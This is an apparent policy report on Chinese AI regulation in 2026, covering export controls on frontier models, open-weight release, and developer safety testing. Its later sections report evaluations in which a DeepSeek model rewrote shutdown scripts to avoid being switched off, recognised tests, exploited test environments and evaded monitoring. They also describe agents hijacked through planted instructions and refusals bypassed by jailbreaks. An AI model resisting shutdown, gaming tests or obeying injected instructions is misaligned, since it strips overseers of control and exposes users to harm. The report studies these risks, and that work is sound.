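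A software agent that controls physical equipment is hard to classify as either software or a product. The power-grid agent runs on a server and produces only commands, but those commands can cut off a hospital's power. A court could treat the agent as software and look for fault, or treat the agent and the switches as one defective product, which would be much better for injured patients because they would not have to prove fault.

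Autonomy is also one of the factors Article 3 lists for deciding fault, along with transparency, the possible harm, the precautions that were technically possible, and the user's ability to foresee and control the damage. The article does not specify whether greater autonomy should count for or against the developer. The natural argument is that an agent acting without approval leaves its user less able to prevent harm, so its developer should have to take more care. A developer could reply that nobody can foresee everything such a system will do. Judges will have to choose between these arguments case by case.

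Victims also get some help with evidence, which the company usually holds. If a company refuses without good reason to produce its records, the court may accept the victim's account of what they contain.

Liability gives companies a reason to guard against harms that have a victim, a culprit and damages the company can pay. It is weaker against a catastrophe, because damages beyond what a company can pay do not add to the deterrent, and a notice from the injured party would come too late.

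### A service can be switched off, but published weights cannot

If officials discovered that Lychee gave reliable instructions for making a nerve agent, they could order the company to take it offline. Every user would lose access at once, because the model runs on the company's servers. The engineers could then retrain it, and nobody could keep using the old version unless someone had stolen it.

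MiniCPM is a family of small open models from the Beijing start-up ModelBest. By July 2026 people had downloaded its models more than 38 million times from GitHub, Hugging Face and other sites, according to Merits & Tree. The version released in May 2026 has 1 billion parameters and is designed to run on a user's own device. Nothing suggests that it is dangerous, but if officials found a serious danger, they could close ModelBest's own services, have Chinese websites delete the files and press phone makers to update their devices. But a copy on a laptop in Brazil would keep working, because it doesn't need to contact a server in China. No one knows how many copies survive or where they are, though the number is surely below 38 million because many downloads are repeats.

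The same goes for any copies that people had made of the nine datasets before the CAC had them taken down.

The courts will not put much pressure on open developers either. The Supreme People's Court's guidance allows judges to clear a developer who offers code modules free and open-source and has publicly explained their functions and security risks. Shen Weixing, who heads an institute for AI and law at Tsinghua University, told state television that such developers cannot control what others build later. The regulator lacks a remedy for the same reason. The exemption refers to code, so it is unclear whether judges will extend it to a model's weights, but under the guidance they should also consider how much less control an open developer has.

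## July–December 2026: Export thresholds for frontier models

Export law can apply to publishing a model's weights, which the CAC's rules do not clearly cover. A laboratory in Hangzhou that posts a model for anyone to download also makes it available outside China, and the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) can treat that as a technology export.

By June 2026 MOFCOM was discussing controls on frontier models with the companies that build them, and in October it published a draft list. The draft includes the compute threshold that TC260's first framework had left blank, along with a limit on model size and a test based on world rankings.

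### Closed meetings and a blocked sale

In June and early July, MOFCOM officials met leading technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, to discuss limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. Officials from the NDRC, the planning agency, also attended. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story of 8 July carried by AsiaOne, cites three unnamed sources for this account. The limits under discussion covered unreleased models and, according to two of the sources, both open and closed models.

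One source said officials had also discussed harsher measures, which would make the leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law and restrict who may fund Chinese AI start-ups. Officials had not settled on anything, and two sources thought that any limits might apply only to future models. Two weeks later, the Financial Times reported that MOFCOM was also consulting chip companies, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026).

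Two of Reuters' sources said that the authorities were deeply worried about Mythos, the Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, and feared that Washington might use it against China. An export control on Chinese models would not restrict an American one, so this fear alone cannot explain the talks, but it may have made officials think harder about who would get a Chinese equivalent. They also had a recent example from the US, where the government had ordered Anthropic in June to keep foreign nationals away from its most advanced models. Anthropic briefly switched them off for everyone because it could not check users' nationality.

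The other worry was that Chinese technology would leave through a company sale. Manus, an AI agent developed in China, became popular in the spring of 2025, and its company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer. In December the American company Meta announced that it would buy Manus for at least 2 billion dollars. Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks, and in April 2026 the NDRC's foreign investment review office prohibited the purchase. Manus said in August that the deal was off. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article in the magazine 南风窗, recounts the case and argues that it pushed the government towards formal export rules. The NDRC had stopped one sale, but companies had no list of AI technologies that were too valuable to sell.

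At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts had already proposed a tiered scheme for open models. Basic open-source tools would require a simple filing and more advanced ones a security review, while the most sensitive frontier models would stay unpublished or serve domestic users only. A journal of the Supreme People's Court printed a summary. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, concluded that the government was moving towards such tiers. They added that it had a reason to move slowly, because open weights help to make up for China's shortage of computing power and give its chipmakers a model to optimise for.

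In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) was less sure where policy was heading. Xi had endorsed open source in his July speech and, in the next point, "security and controllability". Webster concluded in August that Beijing wanted both and had not yet decided how to balance them.

### One announcement with two legal effects

On 16 October, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry issued Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026). It mainly proposes adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The public could comment until 15 November. No final version appears to have come out by early December, so the proposed bans and licences are not yet law.

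The rest of the announcement took effect on the day of publication. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, anyone who wants to export a technology on the draft list must first register the export on MOFCOM's online platform. This requirement also covers exports begun but not finished by 16 October.

The catalogue long predates the present alarm about AI, and the ministries have revised it several times since 2001. According to CSET's introduction to its translation of the July 2025 edition, prohibited technologies may not leave China under any circumstances, while other laws set out how officials review restricted ones. The 2023 edition lists the grounds for a ban, including national security, the public interest, public morality and human health.

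A separate system under the Export Control Law covers dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The law firm Han Kun's *AI 企业出海（三）* (2026) describes the two systems as parallel but not fully overlapping. A company with a model of military value has to check both.

### The bans and the restrictions

The ministries classed 14 of the 40 technologies as prohibited and 26 as restricted. The table lists the main AI entries, based on the ministry's explanations and 南风窗's account of the annex.

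| Technology | Proposed class | Threshold or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Large models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service | Prohibited | Any size |
| Agents mainly for critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited | High performance, by the same measures as restricted agents |
| AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | Prohibited | None in the ministry's summary |
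| Large models trained on "important data" and then offered as a service | Restricted | Any size |
| Core technology of frontier models | Restricted | 10²⁶ FLOP, 2 trillion parameters or a place in the global top ten |
| Other high-performance agents | Restricted | For example, planning chains of 20 or more subtasks |
| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Restricted | None in the ministry's summary |
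| Design of AI processors and memory chips | Restricted | Technical criteria such as a 14-nanometre process or finer |
| Technology for large computing clusters | Restricted | Clusters of 10,000 accelerator chips |

The ban on models trained on core data mainly concerns the data, not what a model can do. The Data Security Law defines core data as those that bear on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. A language model can memorise parts of its training data and repeat them, so exporting a model of any size may export the data. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV that officials often use to explain policy, makes the same point about size in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026).

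The entry on malicious code comes closest to a rule about dangerous abilities, but its name doesn't make clear whether it covers only tools built for attacks or any model that can write and alter malicious code. Under the narrower reading, a general-purpose frontier model with strong hacking skills could still be exported. Under the broader reading, the best Chinese models would become unexportable as they improved, and publishing them openly would also be illegal, because no licence exists for a prohibited technology.

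Under the next entry on cybersecurity, the ministries would merely restrict AI that finds vulnerabilities, presumably because defenders need it to repair their own software. But finding a flaw is usually the first step in exploiting it, and a single general model may do both. The final catalogue will have to specify which entry applies to such a model.

For agents, the ministries propose performance tests. According to 南风窗, an agent needs a licence if it meets any one of three sets of conditions:

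- It can break a task into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, with at least 80 percent accuracy, and complete at least 90 percent of them.
- It can coordinate at least 60 agents at once, with limits on delay and inconsistency.
- It can work with at least 200 outside tools and choose the right one at least 90 percent of the time.

An agent also needs a licence if it meets a set of conditions on fast, complex decisions, including beating 90 percent of people in standard strategy games. 南风窗 thinks this could cover the decision engines behind some computer games, though not the games themselves.

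The power-grid agent in the earlier example would probably pass the planning test, and because it serves critical infrastructure, its owner could not export it at all. The same agent, rebuilt to plan deliveries for a supermarket chain, would need only a licence. MOFCOM considers both ability and use, as TC260 does when it grades risk. The percentages are less exact than they seem, since a 90 percent success rate means little until the tasks are specified.

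### Compute, size or rank

A frontier model needs to meet only one of the three conditions in the table. The compute condition is the easiest to calculate. For a language model, a common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and D is the number of tokens in its training data. The 6 comes from counting arithmetic. Each active parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, a multiplication and an addition, and in about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it.

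Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in 2025, uses 32 billion parameters per token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.55 × 10¹³) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is 3 percent of the threshold. To reach 10²⁶ with the same number of active parameters, Moonshot would have needed about 520 trillion tokens, 34 times as many as it used. The formula covers only the main training run. Later reinforcement learning adds to the total, but it would have to use many times the compute of the main run to reach the threshold.

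K2 is a "mixture of experts", a design that divides a model into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token. It has about a trillion parameters but activates about 3 percent of them at a time. The design saves computing power, which is useful to companies that cannot freely buy American chips. It also means that a model's measured size depends heavily on whether one counts all its parameters or only the active ones.

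If the laboratory in Hangzhou trained a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, on 30 trillion tokens, the formula would put its training compute at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 9 percent of the compute threshold. The laboratory would still need a licence to export the model because it has over 2 trillion total parameters. (南风窗 applies the size test to total parameters, which seems the natural reading.) If the engineers cut the model to 1.9 trillion parameters, it would fall below the size limit too, but it would still be restricted if it ranked among the ten best in the world.

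According to the magazine 南风窗, Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 each have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion and, in the magazine's view, qualifies only because it ranks in the top ten.

The Biden administration used the figure of 10²⁶ in 2023 to decide which developers had to report to the government, and again in January 2025 in a framework for controlling exports of chips and model weights. The Trump administration dropped that framework before companies had to comply. The Chinese think tank CCID translated it as *人工智能扩散框架* (2025) that May, hoping to help Chinese government departments. MOFCOM probably took its number from the framework, but there is no proof that it did.

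The American framework controlled the weights of certain closed models but not those of open models. MOFCOM's draft would apply to both, though its rules for open publication are lenient. The Chinese drafters also added size and rank as criteria to make sure the list would cover efficient models. A list based on compute alone might have missed most of the models that Chinese companies are proudest of.

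Rank is the hardest condition to apply. In their public explanations, neither MOFCOM nor the state media name a leaderboard. A model may come ninth in programming and fourteenth in mathematics, and leaderboards mostly test models after release, but an exporter needs to know the rank before then. In a published interview, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), MOFCOM's spokesperson said that exporters must decide for themselves whether the interim duty applies. A cautious company near the boundary will probably register, but one in a hurry could avoid registering by citing a ranking that puts its model eleventh.

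A model can also drop out of the top ten without changing. If American laboratories release two better models, the ninth-placed model falls to eleventh. The limits on compute and size do not shift when new models are released, but the ministries have promised to revise the catalogue as technology advances and to remove outdated entries.

### Ways for a bank in Frankfurt to use the model

Under the spokesperson's test, restricted technology is exported when it moves from inside China to outside. If a bank in Frankfurt wants to use the Hangzhou laboratory's model, whose weights have not yet been published, the legal consequences depend on how the bank gets access.

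| Route | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| The bank uses an API, an app or a website | No export licence |
| The laboratory runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence |
| The laboratory installs the model on the bank's servers | Ordinary licence |
| The laboratory publishes the weights for everyone | Automatic licence |
| The bank downloads the weights after publication | No export licence |

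With an API, only questions and answers cross the border, and the model stays with the laboratory. Someone abroad could still use it to plan a cyberattack, but the laboratory can keep logs, block the user or shut the service down. Excluding APIs is therefore defensible on safety grounds as well as good for business. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), another Reuters story, notes that the exclusion lets companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad.

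The spokesperson also excluded "lightweight" versions that run on a user's own device. This exclusion is harder to reconcile with the general test, because the parameters reach the foreign user. Presumably the ministry expects such versions to be much weaker than the restricted original.

The spokesperson said automatic licences would cover not only open publication and a company's own overseas cloud, but also computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad, chip manufacturing abroad, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards. The ministry promises that exporters in these additional categories will "basically" be able to send the technology as soon as they report it. Members of the new World AI Cooperation Organization would get further help with exports for training, technology sharing and joint rule-making.

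The catalogue does not cover technology that is already public. According to 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), models that companies have already opened are exempt, while future open releases can get an automatic licence. Kimi K3 therefore needs no licence, but a successor with new weights would, because publishing one version does not make the next one public. ERNIE 5.0 is not exempt because Baidu has not released its weights.

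As the middle of the table shows, giving the model to one identifiable bank, under a contract that could forbid copying, requires an ordinary licence, while giving it to everyone, including the bank, requires only an automatic one. This makes more sense if MOFCOM mainly wants to prevent a foreign company from quietly acquiring technology that others lack than if it simply wants to keep a dangerous model out of the wrong hands, which would call for stricter control of open publication. Open publication gives no buyer an exclusive advantage, and it makes more people dependent on Chinese models.

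### DeepSeek and MiniMax register

The interim duty to register applies when an exporter transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control together with the technology. MOFCOM can also require registration in other cases. The rule on foreign control would have covered the sale of Manus.

The announcement's list of cases does not mention open publication, but the second case seems to cover it because an open licence permits people abroad to use the technology. The registration form suits open publication less well because it requires the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price, none of which has a single answer for a free public download.

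The best evidence that the duty applies to open models is a post by Yuyuan Tantian from late on 22 October. It reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered since the announcement, then released technology openly and licensed it for use overseas. The post doesn't give the registration dates or name the models, but the two companies must have registered between 16 and 22 October, so the procedure can take less than a week.

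English reports made this sound more like permission. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026) quotes a translation in which the companies "obtained" rights to open-source and license their models. The Chinese sentence says only that they went through the formalities and then open-sourced and licensed the models. Announcement No. 48 requires exporters to supply information but contains no step at which an official approves or refuses, so officials may not have made any decision.

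The post was also meant to reassure readers who feared that China was ending AI exports, and two well-known companies made good examples. According to Stan, neither company had immediately answered Reuters' questions. The post's claim is plausible, but its only source is an account with close ties to the state.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, when the duty was in force. If that model is about as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, Moonshot should have registered first. Yuyuan Tantian's post does not show whether it did, because the post predates the release and names only the other two companies. The CAC publishes every completed filing, but the announcement does not provide for a public list of registrations, so outsiders depend on what companies and officials choose to reveal.

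Open releases continued after the proposal. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported on 22 October that people could download GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, which had attended the summer meetings.

### Safety or advantage

The spokesperson's first reason for listing AI was safety. Technology that writes malicious code, the spokesperson said, could help people attack critical infrastructure, military systems and core government networks, and would endanger China and everyone else if "non-state actors" obtained it. The ministry also wanted to keep AI under human control and work with other countries against the risks of "proliferation and loss of control". Xinhua's report of the interview, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), repeats these passages at length.

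Xi had spoken of loss of control in a non-binding speech in July. In October a ministry used the phrase to justify a measure that companies have to obey. The reference to non-state actors also echoes what Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, had said he wanted from the talks with Beijing. Associated Press' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026) reports that the proposal came as the two governments were making progress on AI safety and on a channel for reporting incidents. Beijing may have wanted to show that it could control its own side of the problem.

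The ministries also put 12 solar technologies on the list, which suggests that they had motives besides keeping AI under human control. The spokesperson said such technologies have uses in defence and space. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) offers a more commercial explanation. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told the newspaper that the catalogue protects the country's economic and technological interests and stops others from "cherry-picking" its most advanced technology.

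China has used the catalogue this way before. In August 2020, while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the ministries added recommendation algorithms to the restricted class. That gave Beijing a say in whether the sale could include TikTok's algorithm, the most important part of the business. The AI entries would give it a similar say over future deals like the one for Manus.

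Yuyuan Tantian is fairly open about these wider aims. It writes that the system should give China more influence over international rules and let officials intercept transfers that threaten national security. It also contrasts the American framework of 2025, which sorted countries by how far Washington trusted them, with China's proposal to apply the same technical criteria to every destination. The contrast is partly fair, but China would also be sorting countries by giving easier treatment to members of an organisation it founded.

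The account argues that training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips but checking one for dangers takes far fewer, and that open weights let research institutes and governments everywhere do this checking. If this is right, China would have the resources to test every frontier model before its developer published it, but the ministries have not proposed that anyone do so.

The entries serve different purposes. The ban on malicious-code technology addresses a danger to other people. The rules on core and important data protect state and commercial secrets. The entries on chip design and computing clusters protect know-how, since a foreign company that learns how to connect 10,000 processors becomes a competitor but poses only a very indirect threat to public safety.

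The frontier-model entry could serve either purpose. Compute and size are rough measures of capability, and more capable models are often more dangerous, but a small model trained for one harmful task could do more damage than a general model with 2 trillion parameters. Rank seems to measure commercial value more than danger, since a model that falls to eleventh place is worth less to a rival but is no safer.

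The rank test could be defended on safety grounds alone if it ranked only models that attackers can obtain. If attackers can already download ten better models, releasing an eleventh adds little danger. But many of the world's strongest models are closed, with safeguards and monitoring, so an open model outside the top ten could still be the best one available to a criminal.

The draft therefore looks mainly like a way to protect valuable technology, though its strictest controls also seem to reflect a real concern about cyberattacks. The scope of the proposed controls supports this reading, because they would stop technology from leaving China without limiting what companies may offer at home, where people could also misuse a dangerous model. Other Chinese laws punish hacking, but they do not require a laboratory to keep a capable model from the domestic public.

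### What an automatic licence can stop

The ordinary licensing process for technology exports gives officials time and discretion. Under the State Council's regulations on technology trade, the ministries have 30 working days to examine an application, and the exporter may not begin serious negotiations with the buyer until the ministries approve the application. MOFCOM then checks the signed contract before it issues the licence, and it can refuse at either stage.

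An automatic licence removes most of this. MOFCOM grants it because the exporter has reported the transfer, and the promise of immediate export leaves little time to study the model. Nothing in the ministry's explanations requires the developer to provide test results on hacking, biological weapons or deception. Even a model in the red zone of the Shanghai framework could get an automatic licence unless it fell into a prohibited class. At least under the interim rules, the laboratory would judge for itself whether it did.

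MOFCOM would control the publication of models but, unlike the CAC, which tests chatbots, has not proposed any testing. A frontier model's weights could therefore be available online worldwide before any official had tested the model.

The scheme is also milder than the one lawyers suggested in May, which included a security review for advanced open models and no public release for the most sensitive. The ministries kept the idea of tiers, but the top tier depends on training data, purpose and a narrow set of cyber tools, and an ordinary frontier model goes through the fast lane. Industry probably influenced this. Yuyuan Tantian quotes two lawyers who took part in the consultations, which began in the first half of the year. They recalled that the ministries kept adjusting the AI entries as the technology changed, and that the published draft reflected many of the companies' concerns.

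Even so, the licence would change the legal status of open publication. At present, a developer that only posts weights may have to do nothing beyond the interim registration. Under the final catalogue it would need a licence, however easy to get, and publishing without one would be unlawful. MOFCOM would know who was about to release what. If officials were alarmed, they could call the company or summon its managers, and few Chinese developers would ignore them.

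The government could also tighten the rule quickly. The ministries can revise the catalogue without waiting for the legislature to pass an AI law, and could move open releases above a certain level from automatic to ordinary licences. Catherine Thorbecke makes a similar point in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), arguing that Beijing is not shutting off open models now but is making clear that it can.

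The early warning is more useful the earlier it comes, but Announcement No. 48 sets no waiting period between registration and export. If the laboratory in Hangzhou registers in the morning and uploads its weights in the afternoon, officials will have learned little more than the model's name. A two-week delay, with government testers given access to the weights, would give officials a chance to find a serious danger and object. Without a delay, any objection is likely to come after the upload, when the model already counts as public technology and the catalogue no longer applies to it.

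## 2024–2026: What developers test, disclose and hold back

The draft export rules leave developers to decide which dangers to test for, how much to tell the public and whether to hold anything back. Chinese companies have promised since 2024 to look for severe risks, but they have published very few results. In the autumn of 2026, Moonshot said it had deliberately weakened a new model's hacking abilities, and DeepSeek published rules for deciding which of its models people may download.

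### A promise with no stopping point

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed the AI Safety Commitments of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance in December 2024. The alliance is an industry body with close ties to the government. The companies promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses ("red-teaming"), protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can do, and support research on the safety of advanced systems.

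Western developers had made similar promises at a summit in Seoul that May, as had one Chinese company, Zhipu, now called Z.ai. But the Seoul signatories also agreed to define an intolerable level of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. The alliance's text includes no such commitment, so a company could test a model, find it dangerous and publish it anyway without breaking its promises.

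The alliance revised the commitments at the World AI Conference in July 2025, adding passages on frontier risks and international cooperation. The commitments remained voluntary, and the alliance cannot fine a member or keep its model offline.

The closest thing to an outside check is the safety testing run by CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, which works with the alliance to get companies to take part. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, rates this programme the best of three Chinese ones for regular updates. In July 2025 CAICT released results for 15 models from three companies, including two DeepSeek models. Its tests have found high risks in Chinese models, but according to ChinAI, it anonymised most of the results it reported.

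Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to take part, because they can learn about weaknesses and fix them before their customers hear of them. But it also removes most of the pressure to fix them, since a hospital choosing between two open models cannot tell which one did badly, and a developer that ignores a poor result loses no business. The industry ministry, however, can presumably ask its own institute for the names.

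### Nine safety results at launch

The American research firm SemiAnalysis has tried to measure how much Chinese developers disclose. It reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. For each model, it looked for a published safety result that it could match to that specific model. The table uses the totals in China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), and the two middle rows are calculated by subtraction.

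| What the company published | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |
| Some disclosure, but no result for the specific model | 13 | 1.5% |
| A result for the model, after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| A result for the model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |

The share is low partly because most of the 857 releases SemiAnalysis counted must be smaller models, variants and updates. Nine companies have not built that many frontier models in under six years. Few people would expect a separate report on biological weapons for each minor release. A count limited to each company's most capable model would be more informative about catastrophic risk, and the share with a published result might well be higher.

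The count also cannot show how many models went untested. China Economic Review notes that the companies may have run tests privately. In September 2025 Digitimes relayed a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had quietly evaluated its systems for frontier risks. The scope and timing are unknown. Any company with a public chatbot in China has also had to run TC260's content tests and submit the results to the CAC, which does not publish them. The CAC therefore holds many safety reports that SemiAnalysis could not count, though most of their contents would concern politics and discrimination.

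For 848 of the 857 releases, customers had no published result for the model on the day it came out. If the weights are open, a result published three months later may reach people only after they have downloaded the model.

According to Digitimes, experts believe that official vigilance about AI threats leads Chinese companies to be discreet, to avoid damaging market confidence. Sarah Sun, who directs the Singapore nonprofit AI Governance Exchange, contrasted this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish risk reports partly to help raise money. If this is right, official attention to AI risk may have made Chinese developers disclose less, because publishing an alarming result gives regulators a reason to act.

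Such companies will tend to score lower in safety rankings that reward disclosure. Outside experts graded eight developers for the *AI Safety Index* (2025), which the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published that December. Z.ai and DeepSeek received a D, as did Meta and xAI, and Alibaba received a D-minus. The highest grade, given to Anthropic and OpenAI, was only a C-plus. But the reviewers praised several practices that Chinese law requires, including content labels and incident reporting. They thought that these rules and the voluntary national standards gave Chinese companies stronger basic accountability than Western ones on some indicators.

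### DeepSeek pays for an outside test

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in late November 2026, gave the public a much fuller account of one leading Chinese model. Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that helped write the framework of yellow and red lines, compared the model with its predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

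DeepSeek commissioned the work. According to Concordia AI, the two sides agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek had no part in designing the tests and could not change or veto the findings. These are sensible protections, but an evaluator that hopes for more commissions still has some reason to be lenient. The testers sent questions and tasks to the model through an API and did not examine its internal workings.

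They ran many of the tests twice, with and without *guardrails*, the extra filters that a company puts around a model on its own servers. The version without guardrails is closer to what somebody gets by downloading the weights.

| Area | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Helps users to find and exploit flaws, but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biology | Beats human baselines on some tests and may make certain dual-use work easier to understand |
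| Chemistry | Knows a good deal, but less than the strongest models in the comparison |
| Manipulation | Worse than its predecessor at covert manipulation; refuses harmful persuasion more often than before, but less often than the other models |
| Loss of control | Limited ability to copy or improve itself or to act secretly for long, but sometimes resists being shut down |

V4 Pro was less capable of causing harm than the best open and closed models in all five areas. But without guardrails, in 40 percent of relevant cases, it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off. Guardrails reduced this to 12 percent, but the downloaded model doesn't have them unless users build their own filters.

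Neither figure predicts how often this would happen in ordinary use. The testers chose situations meant to provoke the behaviour, and the model often recognised the shutdown test as a test. This recognition could distort the result in either direction. A model might behave better because it suspected it was being watched, or treat the shutdown as a puzzle because nothing real was at stake. Concordia AI advises caution about these results for that reason. Its staff also noticed that the model tended to look up answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving problems normally.

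Deliberate attacks made a larger difference. When testers kept adjusting their prompts to get around the model's refusals, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails restored 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

A month earlier, a Chinese safety group had reported similar weaknesses in DeepSeek's latest model, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The model had better safety controls than earlier versions, but it could still switch off a program meant to stop it, exploit blind spots in monitoring and, on long tasks, follow instructions to deceive.

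American tests point to the same weakness in DeepSeek's older models. *Red Lines*, a report on seven Chinese developers by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, warns that agents built on DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. The figure comes from a September 2025 evaluation by CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which planted the instructions in material that the agents read while working. CAISI also found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its refusals, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

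DeepSeek has since replaced those models. The test measured how easily a stranger could take over an agent, which gives little indication of how much damage the agent could do. The result is still striking when compared with the political tests, where DeepSeek refused far more questions than any American model. Officials withhold a filing number over a model's political answers, but until 2026 developers had no comparable reason to make a model hard to hijack.

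The think tank argues more broadly that governments should judge Chinese models by what they can do, and worry less about how far they trail American ones. It wants the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of release. The assessments would help companies decide whether to install a model, but copies of open weights could spread before then.

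### Moonshot removes hacking material

A developer that publishes weights cannot rely on guardrails, so it has to make the model itself less dangerous. Moonshot tried to do this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026, by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. The model's predecessor scored 33 percent.

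The new model gained 48 points on its predecessor and would have gained 57.5 without the removal, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. This is not very surprising, because hacking draws on general skill at programming and reasoning, and a model can learn both from harmless software. Removing more material would probably lower the score further, but at some point it would make Kimi worse at programming, which is much of what customers pay for.

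The 9.5-point loss also overstates the protection if users can undo it. Anyone with the weights can train the model further, and an experienced attacker could supply the missing material. Still, the measure does more than an external filter, which stays on Moonshot's servers when somebody downloads the model. The scientists who met in London in April had suggested the same approach for dangerous biological knowledge, where it may work better if the knowledge is more specialised and harder to replace.

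Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, after finding a dangerous ability and reducing it somewhat. The model was still far better at hacking than Moonshot's previous one. Whether the release was reasonable depends on how much harm a model that scores 81 percent would enable, and the score alone is not enough to determine that.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek went further on 3 December with a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes it in detail. The company reaffirmed that it would keep publishing weights, but it now decides on publication and online access separately, so a model approved for its website or API does not automatically qualify for download.

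The policy covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) reports that DeepSeek defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably guide, modify or shut down a model. DeepSeek's examples are a model that replicates itself, deceives, seeks power, resists changes to its goals, or builds or improves other AI systems without human direction.

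For each risk, testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the danger to an acceptable level. If a model is intended for download, they have to test it with the server-side guardrails switched off.

DeepSeek then compares the model with both the best models that anyone can download and the best ones available only through a controlled interface. It does this separately for each risk, so an exceptional and dangerous skill shows up even if the model is mediocre overall.

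| Tier | The model's level for a given risk | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, a test without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and the ethics committee's approval |
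| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | As a rule, no publication, unless a red-line analysis confirms a recorded safety margin and the ethics committee approves |

DeepSeek's red lines refer to categories in the second version of the framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead with the release. It could pause the release, choose a different version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

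This gives DeepSeek the stopping point that the 2024 commitments lacked. Its developers know in advance that once a model reaches the global frontier in hacking ability, the default changes to withholding it, and someone must make a special case for letting people download it.

Concordia AI found DeepSeek's V4 Pro 0813 less dangerous than the best open model in every area, which would apparently put it in tier L1 for all of them. DeepSeek could then publish it without a red-line analysis or a committee vote, even though the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 percent of the relevant tests.

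The outcome could differ if the tiers depend on overall risk rather than capability alone. 程 describes L1 models as having lower *risk* than the strongest open model, while Yicai describes them as having lower *capability*. A model with modest skills but a strong tendency to resist shutdown might therefore be L1 under Yicai's description and L2 under 程's. DeepSeek distinguishes between the ability to deceive and the tendency to do so, which suggests that tendency should matter.

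### A threshold that moves

Comparing a model with its rivals makes some sense when criminals can already download a better one, because a company that holds back alone would lose customers and barely improve safety. The comparison also means DeepSeek does not have to decide what score on a hacking test is too high.

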